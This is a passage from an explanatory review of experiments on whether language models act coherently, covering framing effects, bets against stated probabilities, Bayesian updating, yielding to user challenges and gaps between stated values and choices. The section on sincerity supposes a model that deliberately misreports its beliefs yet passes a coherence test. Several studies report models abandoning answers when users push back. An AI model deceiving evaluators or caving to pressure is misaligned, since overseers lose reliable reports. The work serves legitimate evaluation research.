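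q × K × w > d.

Suppose there are N other voters and you have no idea how they will vote, so you treat every split as equally likely. Then q is about 1/N, K is about N/2 and d is about 1/2. The left side is about w/2, so B is better only if w is more than 1. A person who values every life equally is therefore almost exactly indifferent, and a small change in expectations could settle the choice. The other voters have presumably read the same text as you. If the promise that everyone can live makes you expect more votes for B, d falls, and B becomes the better choice as long as a close result remains about as likely. In game theory, a focal point is an option that people expect each other to choose because it stands out.

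A rational agent could therefore choose A in one version and B in the other, even though the outcomes in the table are the same. But most of the models probably weren't thinking this way. Most of their answers came without visible reasoning, and among those, B's share rose from 5.4% to 81.1%. Among answers with visible reasoning, it rose only from 0.3% to 25.4%. The two groups of answers may come from different models, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Wang and Zhang did not ask the models how they expected other people to vote. Asking that, or stating the same expected split in both versions, would show whether expectations explain the switch.

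### Rewordings that change the facts

Some experiments also change facts that a reasonable person could care about. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small models from 2024. One method retold the story to emphasise different values. In their example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The new description leaves out whether the post is harmful, which anyone deciding whether to censor it needs to know, although Hwang and colleagues say that the facts stay the same.

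Retellings of this kind changed between 36% and 47% of the decisions, depending on the model. Emphasising the immediate consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other changed between 23% and 38% of them. The timing of a consequence can also be a good reason to choose differently.

Plain paraphrases are better evidence of incoherence, because they shouldn't give the model any new reason to change its decision. In the comparison with the value-based retellings, paraphrases changed 18% to 22% of the decisions. Hwang and colleagues had sampled each answer several times and taken the majority, which reduces the effect of chance. Making the descriptions more vivid had no more effect on average than paraphrasing them.

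Two wordings test coherence only if someone who saw them together would have no good reason to answer them differently. Yes-or-no questions about the same two actions come closest to this. In other experiments, the researchers also need to hold constant anything the wording might hint at, such as how worried the user is, why somebody scheduled the operation or how other people are likely to vote.

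### Making answers more consistent

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy called probability canonicalization. Before the model sees the user's question, the system rewrites it to state both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. In the test with three models, this cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%.

Canonicalization turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, so the experiment then compares repeated answers to an identical question. The remaining 6.7% is close to the 7.1% disagreement that Zhang and colleagues had already found between repeated answers. Canonicalization could help someone building an advice service, because two users with the same odds would get much the same advice, but it doesn't show that the model itself has become less sensitive to wording. The new sentence may also have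 its own framing effect, since Zhang and colleagues' example puts the favourable probability first and they report no test of the opposite order.

They also kept both wordings and told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative phrasing. This is a better test of the models themselves. The instruction helped much less, and the recommendation still changed in 22.8% of pairs.

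In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) have the model answer a question, rewrite the question with the opposite framing, draw up guidelines for a fair answer to both versions, and then revise its first answer, which takes four calls to the model per question. They tested the method on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but they measured social bias, not changes of decision. In their main test, the text doesn't give enough information to say which of two people fits a description, so the correct answer is "unknown". A model's score measures how far its wrong answers follow stereotypes, and the framing gap is the difference between its scores on favourable and unfavourable questions.

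On that test, DeFrame reduced the average framing gap by 92%. But it also reduced the bias scores themselves by 93%, and two scores that are both close to zero must be close to each other. The framing gap fell less in a test of harmful replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 46%, while the rate of harmful replies fell by 64%.

Hwang and colleagues' method, VALIGN, changes both the prompt and the model's internal activity. The prompt instructs the model to step back from how the situation is presented and follow its core values. VALIGN then adds a pattern of activity taken from the model's own description of its values, and removes patterns that respond to timing and vividness. Changing the activity requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems usually don't have.

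| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonicalization (Zhang and colleagues) | Recommendations that changed between gain and loss wording | 34.2% | 6.7% |
| Instruction to consider both probabilities (Zhang and colleagues) | The same | 34.2% | 22.8% |
| VALIGN (Hwang and colleagues) | Decisions that changed after reframing: Llama / Mistral / Qwen | 28.6% / 21.9% / 32.3% | 13.2% / 18.2% / 21.1% |
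| DeFrame (Lim and colleagues) | Gap between social-bias scores on favourable and unfavourable questions | Varied by model and group | 92% smaller on average |

The percentages in the table don't show which remedy works best, since the researchers used different models and measured different things. A lower percentage isn't always an improvement either. VALIGN made models less likely to change their decisions after the value-based retellings, but some of those retellings left out facts that should have mattered. A model that always chose the first option would also never change its decision if the options stayed in the same order.

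Lee and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to reduce omission bias. Prompts encouraging the models to consider moral principles before answering "yes" or "no" led to fewer double "no" answers and more consistent choices. But some reductions in omission bias came with a shift towards answering "yes" to both questions, so the researchers recommend reporting every combination of answers instead of only the rate of omission bias.

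## Comparing stated probabilities with bets and diagnoses

A model can also contradict itself without any rewording, by stating one probability for an event and acting as if it believed another. Pal and colleagues looked for this in seven models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small.

### Bets on open questions

Their betting experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. The experimenters measured each model's belief both by asking it for a probability, which it could reason about first, and by inferring one from its scores for a one-letter answer, T or F.

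They then gave the model $100 to bet and told it the market's probability, which for the revenue question was 45.4%. This means a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 45.4 cents. By the threshold rule, the model should bet on Yes if its own probability is above 45.4% and on No if it is below.

The prompt also told the model what to maximise. Under linear utility every dollar is worth the same, so the best bet is all $100 on whichever side looks underpriced. Logarithmic utility is a form of risk aversion, and the best share of the money to put on Yes is then

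(p − m) / (1 − m),

where p is the model's probability, m is the market's, and p is the larger. A model that believed 55.4% should therefore bet $18.30.

Each model bet on the side favoured by its own estimate at most 79% of the time, whichever utility function and measure of belief the experimenters used. Under many of these combinations, the GPT models bet against their own estimates more than half the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models would have come closer to the optimal bets for their estimates by betting nothing.

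The models bet consistently, but their bets didn't match the probabilities the experimenters had measured. Poor arithmetic can't explain the mismatch in the stronger models. When Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at lopsided prices, GPT-4o and both Gemini models staked exactly the right amount, and every model except Gemma always chose the right side. Random variation isn't a good explanation either, because the sides each model chose under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 85–90%.

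The models may have bet on different probabilities from the ones they stated. The betting prompt included an instruction to form their own estimate first, so they could have acted on a new one. It also included the market price, which is evidence about what other forecasters think. A model could reasonably move its estimate towards that price, say from 60% to 50%. That would justify a smaller stake, but not a switch to No, since 50% is still above 45.4%.

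A bigger worry is that the model could have copied the worked example in the prompt. For the revenue question, the example used the question's own market price, assumed an estimate ten points higher, and ended with a bet on Yes. A model that copied it would bet on Yes under both utility functions, whatever it had said earlier. The paper does not report whether the bets leaned towards Yes.

The prompt also required a bet, even when a model's estimate was within a point of the market price. The choice of side hardly mattered in those cases, but a mismatch still counted as much as one with a 40-point difference. Separately, one worked example in the coin prompt lists $13.30 as the recommended stake on No, but the formula gives $40 when applied to No. If the experimenters used that example elsewhere, it could have distorted the stakes.

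### Updating on new evidence

A coherent agent's probabilities should also fit together as it learns more. Pal and colleagues tested this with 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. The model saw some of a patient's measurements, such as a glucose level of 106, and had to answer T or F to whether the patient would count as diabetic. In the next turn it saw the remaining measurements and answered again. The experimenters also measured how likely the model considered the new measurements if the patient had diabetes (L₁) and if not (L₀). Bayes' theorem then gives the probability the model should have reached:

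new p = L₁ × p / (L₁ × p + L₀ × (1 − p)).

As an invented example, suppose the model initially gives a 40% probability of diabetes. It then considers the new measurements 60% likely if the patient has diabetes and 20% likely if not. Its new probability of diabetes should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or about 67%.

The paper's abstract reports average differences of up to 30% between the models' updated probabilities and the correct ones, but the main text gives average squared differences. Their square roots range from about 24 percentage points for Llama to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures can be higher than a plain average because squaring gives large errors more weight. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability after seeing all the measurements predicted the diagnosis less well than the earlier probability did.

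This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks, because the probabilities came from one-letter answers. Someone who thinks a patient has a 60% chance of diabetes, and must answer T or F, can sensibly answer T every time, so a score close to 100% for T is compatible with a belief of 60%. The experimenters had tried asking for probabilities in words, but the models often refused. Judging how likely an exact set of measurements is is also hard, so some of the error may come from L₁ and L₀ rather than from the updating.

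For the same six models, the probability calculated from Bayes' theorem predicted the diagnosis better than the one the model gave. This doesn't establish that the models had the right information and combined it badly, because if a model's L₁ and L₀ were equal, the theorem would return the earlier probability, which was already the better predictor.

### Challenges from a user

People also show how confident they are by how readily they back down. Pal and colleagues asked the models questions about code, obscure facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. They then challenged the answers, for instance by telling a model it was wrong, and recorded whether it kept its answer.

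*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* holds that a model should not back down more often when it is more confident, however often it backs down overall. The paper sorts each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculates a rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers the model kept. A score of +1 means that the share rises with every step up in confidence, and −1 means that it falls with every step.

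When confidence was measured from the scores for T and F, the averages were 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.76 for Gemma, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.42 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly but did worse than either GPT model on this measure. A rank correlation does not measure the size of the differences, so a model that kept 50% of its least confident answers and 52% of its most confident ones could still score +1.

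The result can also depend almost entirely on how confidence is measured. On the obscure facts, Llama scored −0.89, which suggests that it was most likely to abandon the answers it was most confident in. When the experimenters instead measured confidence by sampling 100 answers and counting how many agreed with the original, Llama scored +0.64 on the same questions. The first score alone is not enough to call Llama incoherent.

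The wording of a challenge also affects whether a model keeps its answer. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, challenged 2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2. When they only told Mistral to think again carefully, it kept 13% of its answers to questions about causes. When they first asked for a confidence score and explained that they always have models double-check, it kept 98%. Backing down may be reasonable when a challenge is evidence that the answer is wrong, but neither request gave Mistral much new evidence.

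Pawitan and Holmes also asked for fair betting odds on the same kind of question. GPT-4 Turbo gave at least 95% confidence for 78% of its answers, which would justify odds of 19 to 1 or better. It never offered better than even odds. These odds contradict its stated confidence if it understood the request, but the three models seemed to interpret the word "odds" differently.

Some instructions helped. When Pal and colleagues told the three open models to state their confidence after answering, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.77 for Llama, from 0.58 to 0.83 for Gemma and from 0.69 to 0.82 for Mistral. Those scores use repeated answers to measure confidence, but with the T and F scores, only Mistral improved.

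### Accurate models and well-calibrated models

A model's performance on ordinary tests did not reliably predict whether it would act on its beliefs. Pal and colleagues ranked the seven models on accuracy, calibration and consistency. For bets, the correlation between consistency and accuracy ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, depending on the utility function and the measure of belief. The correlation between consistency and calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, so in some conditions the better-calibrated models tended to bet less consistently.

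The betting figures show that models with good records could still bet against their own estimates. With only seven models, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be clearly more than chance, so the figures don't establish that calibration makes betting worse or that accuracy makes it better.

Updating, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.96 with both accuracy and calibration. Part of this correlation is built in, because all three measures use the same updated probability. A model with very extreme updated probabilities would tend to do badly on all three.

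### What a betting test has to assume

An experimenter must assume something about what the bettor wants before concluding that a bet contradicts a belief. Pal and colleagues supplied a goal in the prompt, but the model may not have adopted it, and the prompt said that no real money was involved. Experimenters can pay human subjects according to the outcome, but giving a model a credible reward is much harder.

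A bettor's utility function affects which side of a bet they take, though less than it affects how much they stake. A builder who would lose work in a recession might bet on one even at bad odds, because the winnings would arrive when he most needed them. Someone who loves long shots might back an outsider at bad odds. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, notes that sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, so a test of belief needs some standard of how a rational agent would act.

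Yamin and colleagues try to make that standard as weak as possible. Instead of choosing a utility function, they ask whether *any* near-rational agent could hold the probability the model stated and still act as the model did. Their agent need not always take the best action. It chooses a probability q for each action so as to maximise

the sum of q × (expected utility of the action), minus C(q),

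where C is a cost that can make it worthwhile to spread its choices across several actions. With one choice of C, this becomes the formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to gambles. Other choices describe an agent that stays close to a default policy, or one that guards against the worst case.

In a medical task, the agent's utility may depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else about the patient. Without this restriction, the agent could get higher utility from diagnosing exactly the patients the model diagnosed, and every model would pass.

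### Two conditions for a stated belief

Suppose the agent uses a patient's description only to judge the probability of illness, and then acts on that probability. Among patients with the same probability, any variation in its actions is unrelated to who is really ill. So once we know the stated probability, knowing the action as well should not help us predict whether the patient is ill.

The numbers below are invented. Each model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of illness, and 30 of them turn out to be ill.

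| | Patients it diagnoses | Patients it does not diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40, of whom 12 are ill (30%) | 60, of whom 18 are ill (30%) |
| Model B | 40, of whom 24 are ill (60%) | 60, of whom 6 are ill (10%) |

Both models are perfectly calibrated on these patients, but only Model A meets the condition. Model B gives every patient the same 30%, yet those it diagnoses are six times as likely to be ill as the others, so its decisions evidently reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out.

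A badly calibrated model can pass this test. Suppose 50 of Model A's 100 patients were ill, including 20 of the 40 it diagnosed and 30 of the other 60. Its stated 30% would be wrong, but its diagnoses would add no information about who was ill, because half of each group was ill. To run the test, the researcher needs to know who was ill, which most tests of coherence don't require.

The other condition is that choices must shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With two actions this is simple, because the model should diagnose more often as illness becomes more likely. Yamin and colleagues allow three, since the model can diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The share of deferrals might reasonably rise and then fall, as in these invented figures:

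| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Average value of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.45 |
| High | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.875 |

Here d is how much more an action is worth when the patient is ill than when healthy, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, d is 0 for ruling out illness, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. As illness becomes more likely, actions with a higher d become relatively more attractive, so a near-rational agent's average d should never fall.

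The researchers don't need to know the true values of d. They divide the stated probabilities into five groups, and a computer finds the values of d that make the smallest rise in the average between neighbouring groups as large as possible. If that smallest rise is positive, the average can rise whenever the choices change, and if it is negative, the average must fall somewhere whatever the values of d are.

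Neither condition is enough alone. A model that stated random numbers and acted at random would satisfy the first, because its actions would contain no information about anyone's health. But Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, a near-rational agent who believed the stated probabilities could have produced the same data.

### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested three models released in 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings. The models judged whether a patient had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, or a fever, and whether a crying infant had colic. The first two tasks used real patient or survey data, and the other two used statistical models built by an expert in children's medicine. Each task used 200 cases with five repetitions.

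They checked the first condition by estimating mutual information, which here measures how much knowing the action helps predict the outcome once we know the stated probability. It should be zero, but it was clearly above zero in all 16 combinations of task and model.

They measured the size of the failure by training a program to predict illness from the model's stated probability, then adding the model's action as an input and comparing the errors. The table shows each model's average over the four tasks and the average margin by which it met the second condition.

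| Model | Cut in prediction error from adding the action (95% interval) | Margin on the second condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3% to 8.5%) | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8% to 15.1%) | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2% to 13.5%) | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1% to 24.3%) | 0.074 |

A cut of 5% would reduce an error of 0.200 to 0.190, so for most of these models the stated probability captured nearly all the useful information in the decision. Adding the action cut the error by 16% on average for the heart disease task but only 2% for the fever task.

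The cut in error was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. The repeated cases may partly explain why the two measures differ. For the prediction test, Yamin and colleagues kept all five repetitions of a patient together, so the program never trained on a patient it later had to predict. They describe no similar precaution for the mutual-information test. If that test treated five answers about one patient as five independent patients, it would make chance patterns look more certain than they were.

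A model can also fail because its stated probabilities are noisy or rounded, even if it isn't hiding anything. When the researchers repeated the same question, the stated probability typically varied by about ten percentage points. Suppose a model has a fairly stable view of each patient but states a slightly different number each time. Its decision then gives more information about that view, so the probability and the decision together predict illness better than the probability alone. Rounding has the same effect, because a model that states 30% for every patient it considers 26% to 34% likely to be ill may still make different decisions about them.

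Recalibrating the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill did not help, and there was no reason to expect it to. If we relabel every "30%" as "50%", the group still contains the same patients, and the model's decisions divide them as before. The method Yamin and colleagues used can also merge neighbouring groups, in which case the decisions can add more information beyond the stated probabilities. The estimated mutual information rose in 15 of the 16 combinations.

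The models did better on the second condition. Choices rose strictly with the stated probability in nine combinations, and in another six the data were compatible with no strict rise. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated the order, by a small margin. No model showed a clear rise on diabetes, the weakest task.

Llama's probabilities were also the least stable. When the researchers told it that a standard accuracy measure would be used to score its answer, its probabilities moved by about 22 points, compared with about 10 when they just repeated the original question. For the other models, mentioning the scoring changed the probabilities no more on average than repeating the question did. Smolin and Wilder likewise find that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models.

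### Why a pass does not prove sincerity

Suppose a model always states half the probability it believes. It diagnoses a patient as ill when it believes the probability of illness is above 50%, so it diagnoses everyone for whom it states a probability above 25%. Halving keeps the patients in the same groups and the same order, so the model meets both conditions. It behaves exactly like an honest agent that believes the lower figures and considers a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm.

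This limit comes from allowing any utility function. A bet at known odds could expose the halving, because a model that said 30% but believed 60% would bet on Yes at a market price of 45%. But that conclusion requires assuming that the model's utility was higher when it won. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

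### Naming the reason for a choice

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B can name the features that drive their decisions. They tested each model with and without reasoning.

The model chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four. The model named its choice and the most important attribute, with no further explanation.

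Freedman and Toni used 400 of these problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and kept another 100 for testing. Their formula is

log-odds of choosing A = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄,

where each w is a weight, each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on that attribute, and b allows for a general leaning towards A or B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes 2. Safety is then the main driver of a choice of A, even though the model generally cares more about efficacy.

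The fitted formulas predicted 80.4% of choices on the new problems, compared with 69% for a rule that weighted all four attributes equally. So the models' choices followed a fairly regular pattern. But the attribute a model named was the most influential one in the formula only 61.0% of the time. Random guessing would have matched 25% of the time.

Some of these mismatches are near-ties. The model and the formula disagreed in 42% of cases when the two largest contributions were nearly equal, but in only 11% when one attribute was far ahead. The models also didn't name attributes arbitrarily. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

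The formula could be wrong about what drove a choice, so the researchers tested it on 314 mismatches from three of the models without reasoning, removing one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the attribute the formula had picked changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. In these cases, the formula was usually a better guide to the model's decision than the model's own answer.

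Reasoning improved the match for three of the four models on every topic. When GPT-5-nano chose between policies, the match rose from 55% to 75%. The match fell for Ministral, but that comparison used two separately trained versions of the model, and the reasoning version's choices were also harder to predict. The GPT-5 models reasoned only at a low setting, so a higher one might have improved their answers further.

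## Comparing stated values with choices and with the conduct of agents

If a model states a probability of 60%, an experimenter can work out which side of a bet it should take. Stated values are much less precise. If someone says that honesty matters more than kindness, we still don't know what they would say about a friend's bad haircut. To show that a model acted against its values, an experimenter first has to decide what those values imply in a particular case, and that decision is often open to dispute.

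### Questionnaires and scenarios

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions and paired each with several concrete scenarios. One question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In the matching scenarios, a nurse or an engineer walks into a room, and the model must fill a blank with "she" or "he". The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had to answer with a single word or letter and so could not write out any reasoning first.

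The experimenters asked each general question in ten paraphrases. The share of answers favouring a principle measured the model's stated preference, and the share of scenarios in which its choice fitted the principle measured its revealed preference. The gap between them is

D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle in the general question)|.

A model that endorsed a principle in nine of the ten paraphrases but followed it in half of the scenarios would have a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had a gap of 1, which is a complete reversal.

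It is hard to say how much of this is inconsistency. Suppose a model endorses avoiding stereotypes every time and then picks "she" or "he" at random for both the nurse and the engineer. Its choices are about as free of stereotypes as the format allows. But if "he" for the nurse counts as following the principle and "she" as breaking it, the model is scored as following its principle only half the time, a gap of 0.5.

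Other items have different problems. One pairs a general question about whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner with a scenario in which the model plays a man called Peter and says which of two women he likes. An opinion about people in general isn't a statement of the model's own preference, or of Peter's. Another item's general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one scenario, a car can avoid five pedestrians by hitting one other person, and in another it must hit two. Someone could coherently accept one death to save five people, but not two deaths.

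Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, built a much larger test. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 settings. They used 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. A language model wrote two actions for each value in each setting, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The models under test rated their agreement with each value and, in a separate prompt, chose between the two actions.

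On health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power but chose the action that expressed it. One action the dataset lists under social power is deciding which health care provider the family will visit and making sure everyone complies. Someone could dislike having power over others and still think a person should take charge when a relative is ill, so this choice doesn't clearly contradict the stated value. Twenty-seven annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90 items and judged 88% of the actions correct, but an action can express a value and still be attractive for other reasons.

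Shen and colleagues measured the match between words and actions with F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.179. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 fell in between.

These scores make the gap look larger than it is, because F1 isn't the share of answers that match. GPT-4o-mini's stated value and chosen action disagreed in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15.5%. The researchers coded "disagree" as the positive answer, so the usual formula is

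F1 = 2 × (rejected both times) / (2 × (rejected both times) + mismatches).

The score excludes cases in which the model accepted the value both times. GPT-4o-mini's score implies that the model rejected the value both times in roughly 740 cases and accepted it both times in about 5,500, so most of its consistency came from accepting values. Of the roughly 1,900 cases in which it rejected the value at least once, it did so both times in only about 40%. This could happen if the actions that express a value usually sound constructive, whatever the model has said about the value.

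Three of the models, including GPT-4o-mini, tended to have lower F1 scores for African and Asian countries than for North American and European ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. Since F1 depends on how often a model rejects values, some of this difference might reflect different rejection rates rather than less consistent behaviour.

### Letting the model decline to choose

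In both experiments, the models had to pick one of two actions or answers in the concrete cases, even if they had no view. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this forced choice matters. The study used 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, taken from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The models first compared the values in the abstract, two at a time, which produced one ranking. They then chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, and each choice moved the values behind the chosen action up a second ranking. The experimenters then calculated the rank correlation between the two.

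When the models had to choose in both parts, the correlations varied widely. They rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, when the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When the models could give these neutral answers in both parts, many correlations fell to around zero or below.

The experimenters drop neutral answers before they calculate the rankings. A model with no view about privacy versus creativity would add noise if it had to pick one, so they keep only the comparisons on which it has a definite view. In the dilemmas, however, some models gave neutral answers almost every time, so their second ranking was based on only a few choices. For those models, a correlation near zero is weak evidence of a contradiction. Someone who says that the choice between truthfulness and privacy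 depends on the situation, and then decides case by case, is consistent.

The higher correlations are also limited because between 48% and 100% of each model's abstract comparisons were neutral. A correlation of 0.7 therefore describes only the pairs on which the model stated a preference, which were at most about half. Whether the gap seems to shrink in more capable models also depends on the answer options. More capable models had higher correlations (0.58 across 16 models) when neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract comparisons, but there was no clear relationship when all comparisons forced a choice.

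Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before the user's question. A few small models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, became modestly more consistent with their stated values, but many others, including the Claude models, became less consistent. So the gap isn't simply due to the stated values being missing from the model's context window. Still, a ranking of 16 values gives little guidance in a dilemma, because it doesn't specify which values are at stake or how large a breach of privacy would outweigh a small lie.

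The values a model expresses also depend on the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave dilemmas to five families of small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. For each dilemma, the models gave a short decision and, separately, wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the most important. The values behind the short decisions correlated only weakly with the values that came first in the long answers. Chatbot training modestly improved the match.

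Part of that weak match comes from the long answers themselves. For the Olmo model, the order of values varied across repeated long answers to the same dilemmas, so those answers couldn't have matched its short decisions closely either. A single decision also counts in favor of every value that supports it. If a model thinks Emma should disclose, it may care about honesty, courage or compassion, and it takes many dilemmas to tell which.

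### Fitting a utility to each outcome

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about coherence in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, for example saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The 510 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. The team estimated a utility for each outcome from many such choices.

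Their method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the value of an outcome as varying a little from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a spread of σ. The probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is then

Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 92% of the time. When one set of utilities fits all the choices well, a single scale of value is enough to summarise them.

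The choices did fit such a scale, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit and other signs of coherence improved in larger and more capable models. One such sign is transitivity, which means that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The models also had some preferences that developers presumably never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

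The basic result holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The utilities correctly predicted on average 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. Some of these predictions were probably easy, because many outcomes combined a group with a number of lives saved, and if a model prefers saving more lives, the number alone is often enough to predict its choice.

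Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that such results depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the test. They report that Mazeika and colleagues' main findings don't replicate when a model can also answer that it is indifferent between the two options.

The forced choices are still informative. If a model had no leaning, its choices should come out about even once the experimenter balances the order of the options, so a stable ranking of nationalities shows that something tips them. That matters if someone uses the model to make decisions where it can't abstain. But the ranking doesn't show how strong any preference is. A shopper who can't tell two brands of salt apart may reach for the blue packet every time, and her forced choices would look just like those of someone devoted to the blue brand. The neutral answer is also imperfect evidence,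 since a chatbot may have learned in training to say that all nationalities count equally.

Khan and colleagues found other effects of format in five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they reversed the order of the answer scale on opinion-survey questions, or asked for a number instead of the full answer, the models' answers often shifted by more than a typical difference between countries in human surveys.

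### Improving one of the options

Fitting utilities to a fixed list of outcomes also doesn't show how a model would judge outcomes that aren't on the list. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore changed the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. A model that chooses A+ over A, A over B and B over A+ has circular preferences.

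They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, changing one property at a time. They used another model, GPT-5.5, to check that each set of seven had a clear order from worst to best. Each version then competed with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, with the order of the options reversed in half the runs. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each competitor, and a coherent model's curve should never fall:

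p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75% and 90% fail the test, because the fifth version wins less often than the fourth.

When choosing directly between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, only 59.5% of the curves had no dip. The models could evidently recognise an improvement, but they often undervalued it when the alternative was something else.

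The table shows the six models that Ajavi and colleagues tested with reasoning both off and on. The last two columns give the share of curves in which the model's choices followed a statistically clear trend from the worst version to the best.

| Model | No dip, reasoning off | No dip, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
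| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning reduced the number of curves with dips in five of the six models, by a large margin in the GPT-5.4 family. Larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 at both reasoning settings, and the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajavi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale.

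A weakness of the score is that a completely flat curve passes, so a model that always prefers the competitor gets a perfect score, however much the other option improves. That can be a coherent preference, but it doesn't show that the model gives any weight to the improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score in the table and also the flattest curves. Reasoning made a clear trend less common in all six models, so some of the improvement in scores may come from models sticking to one option.

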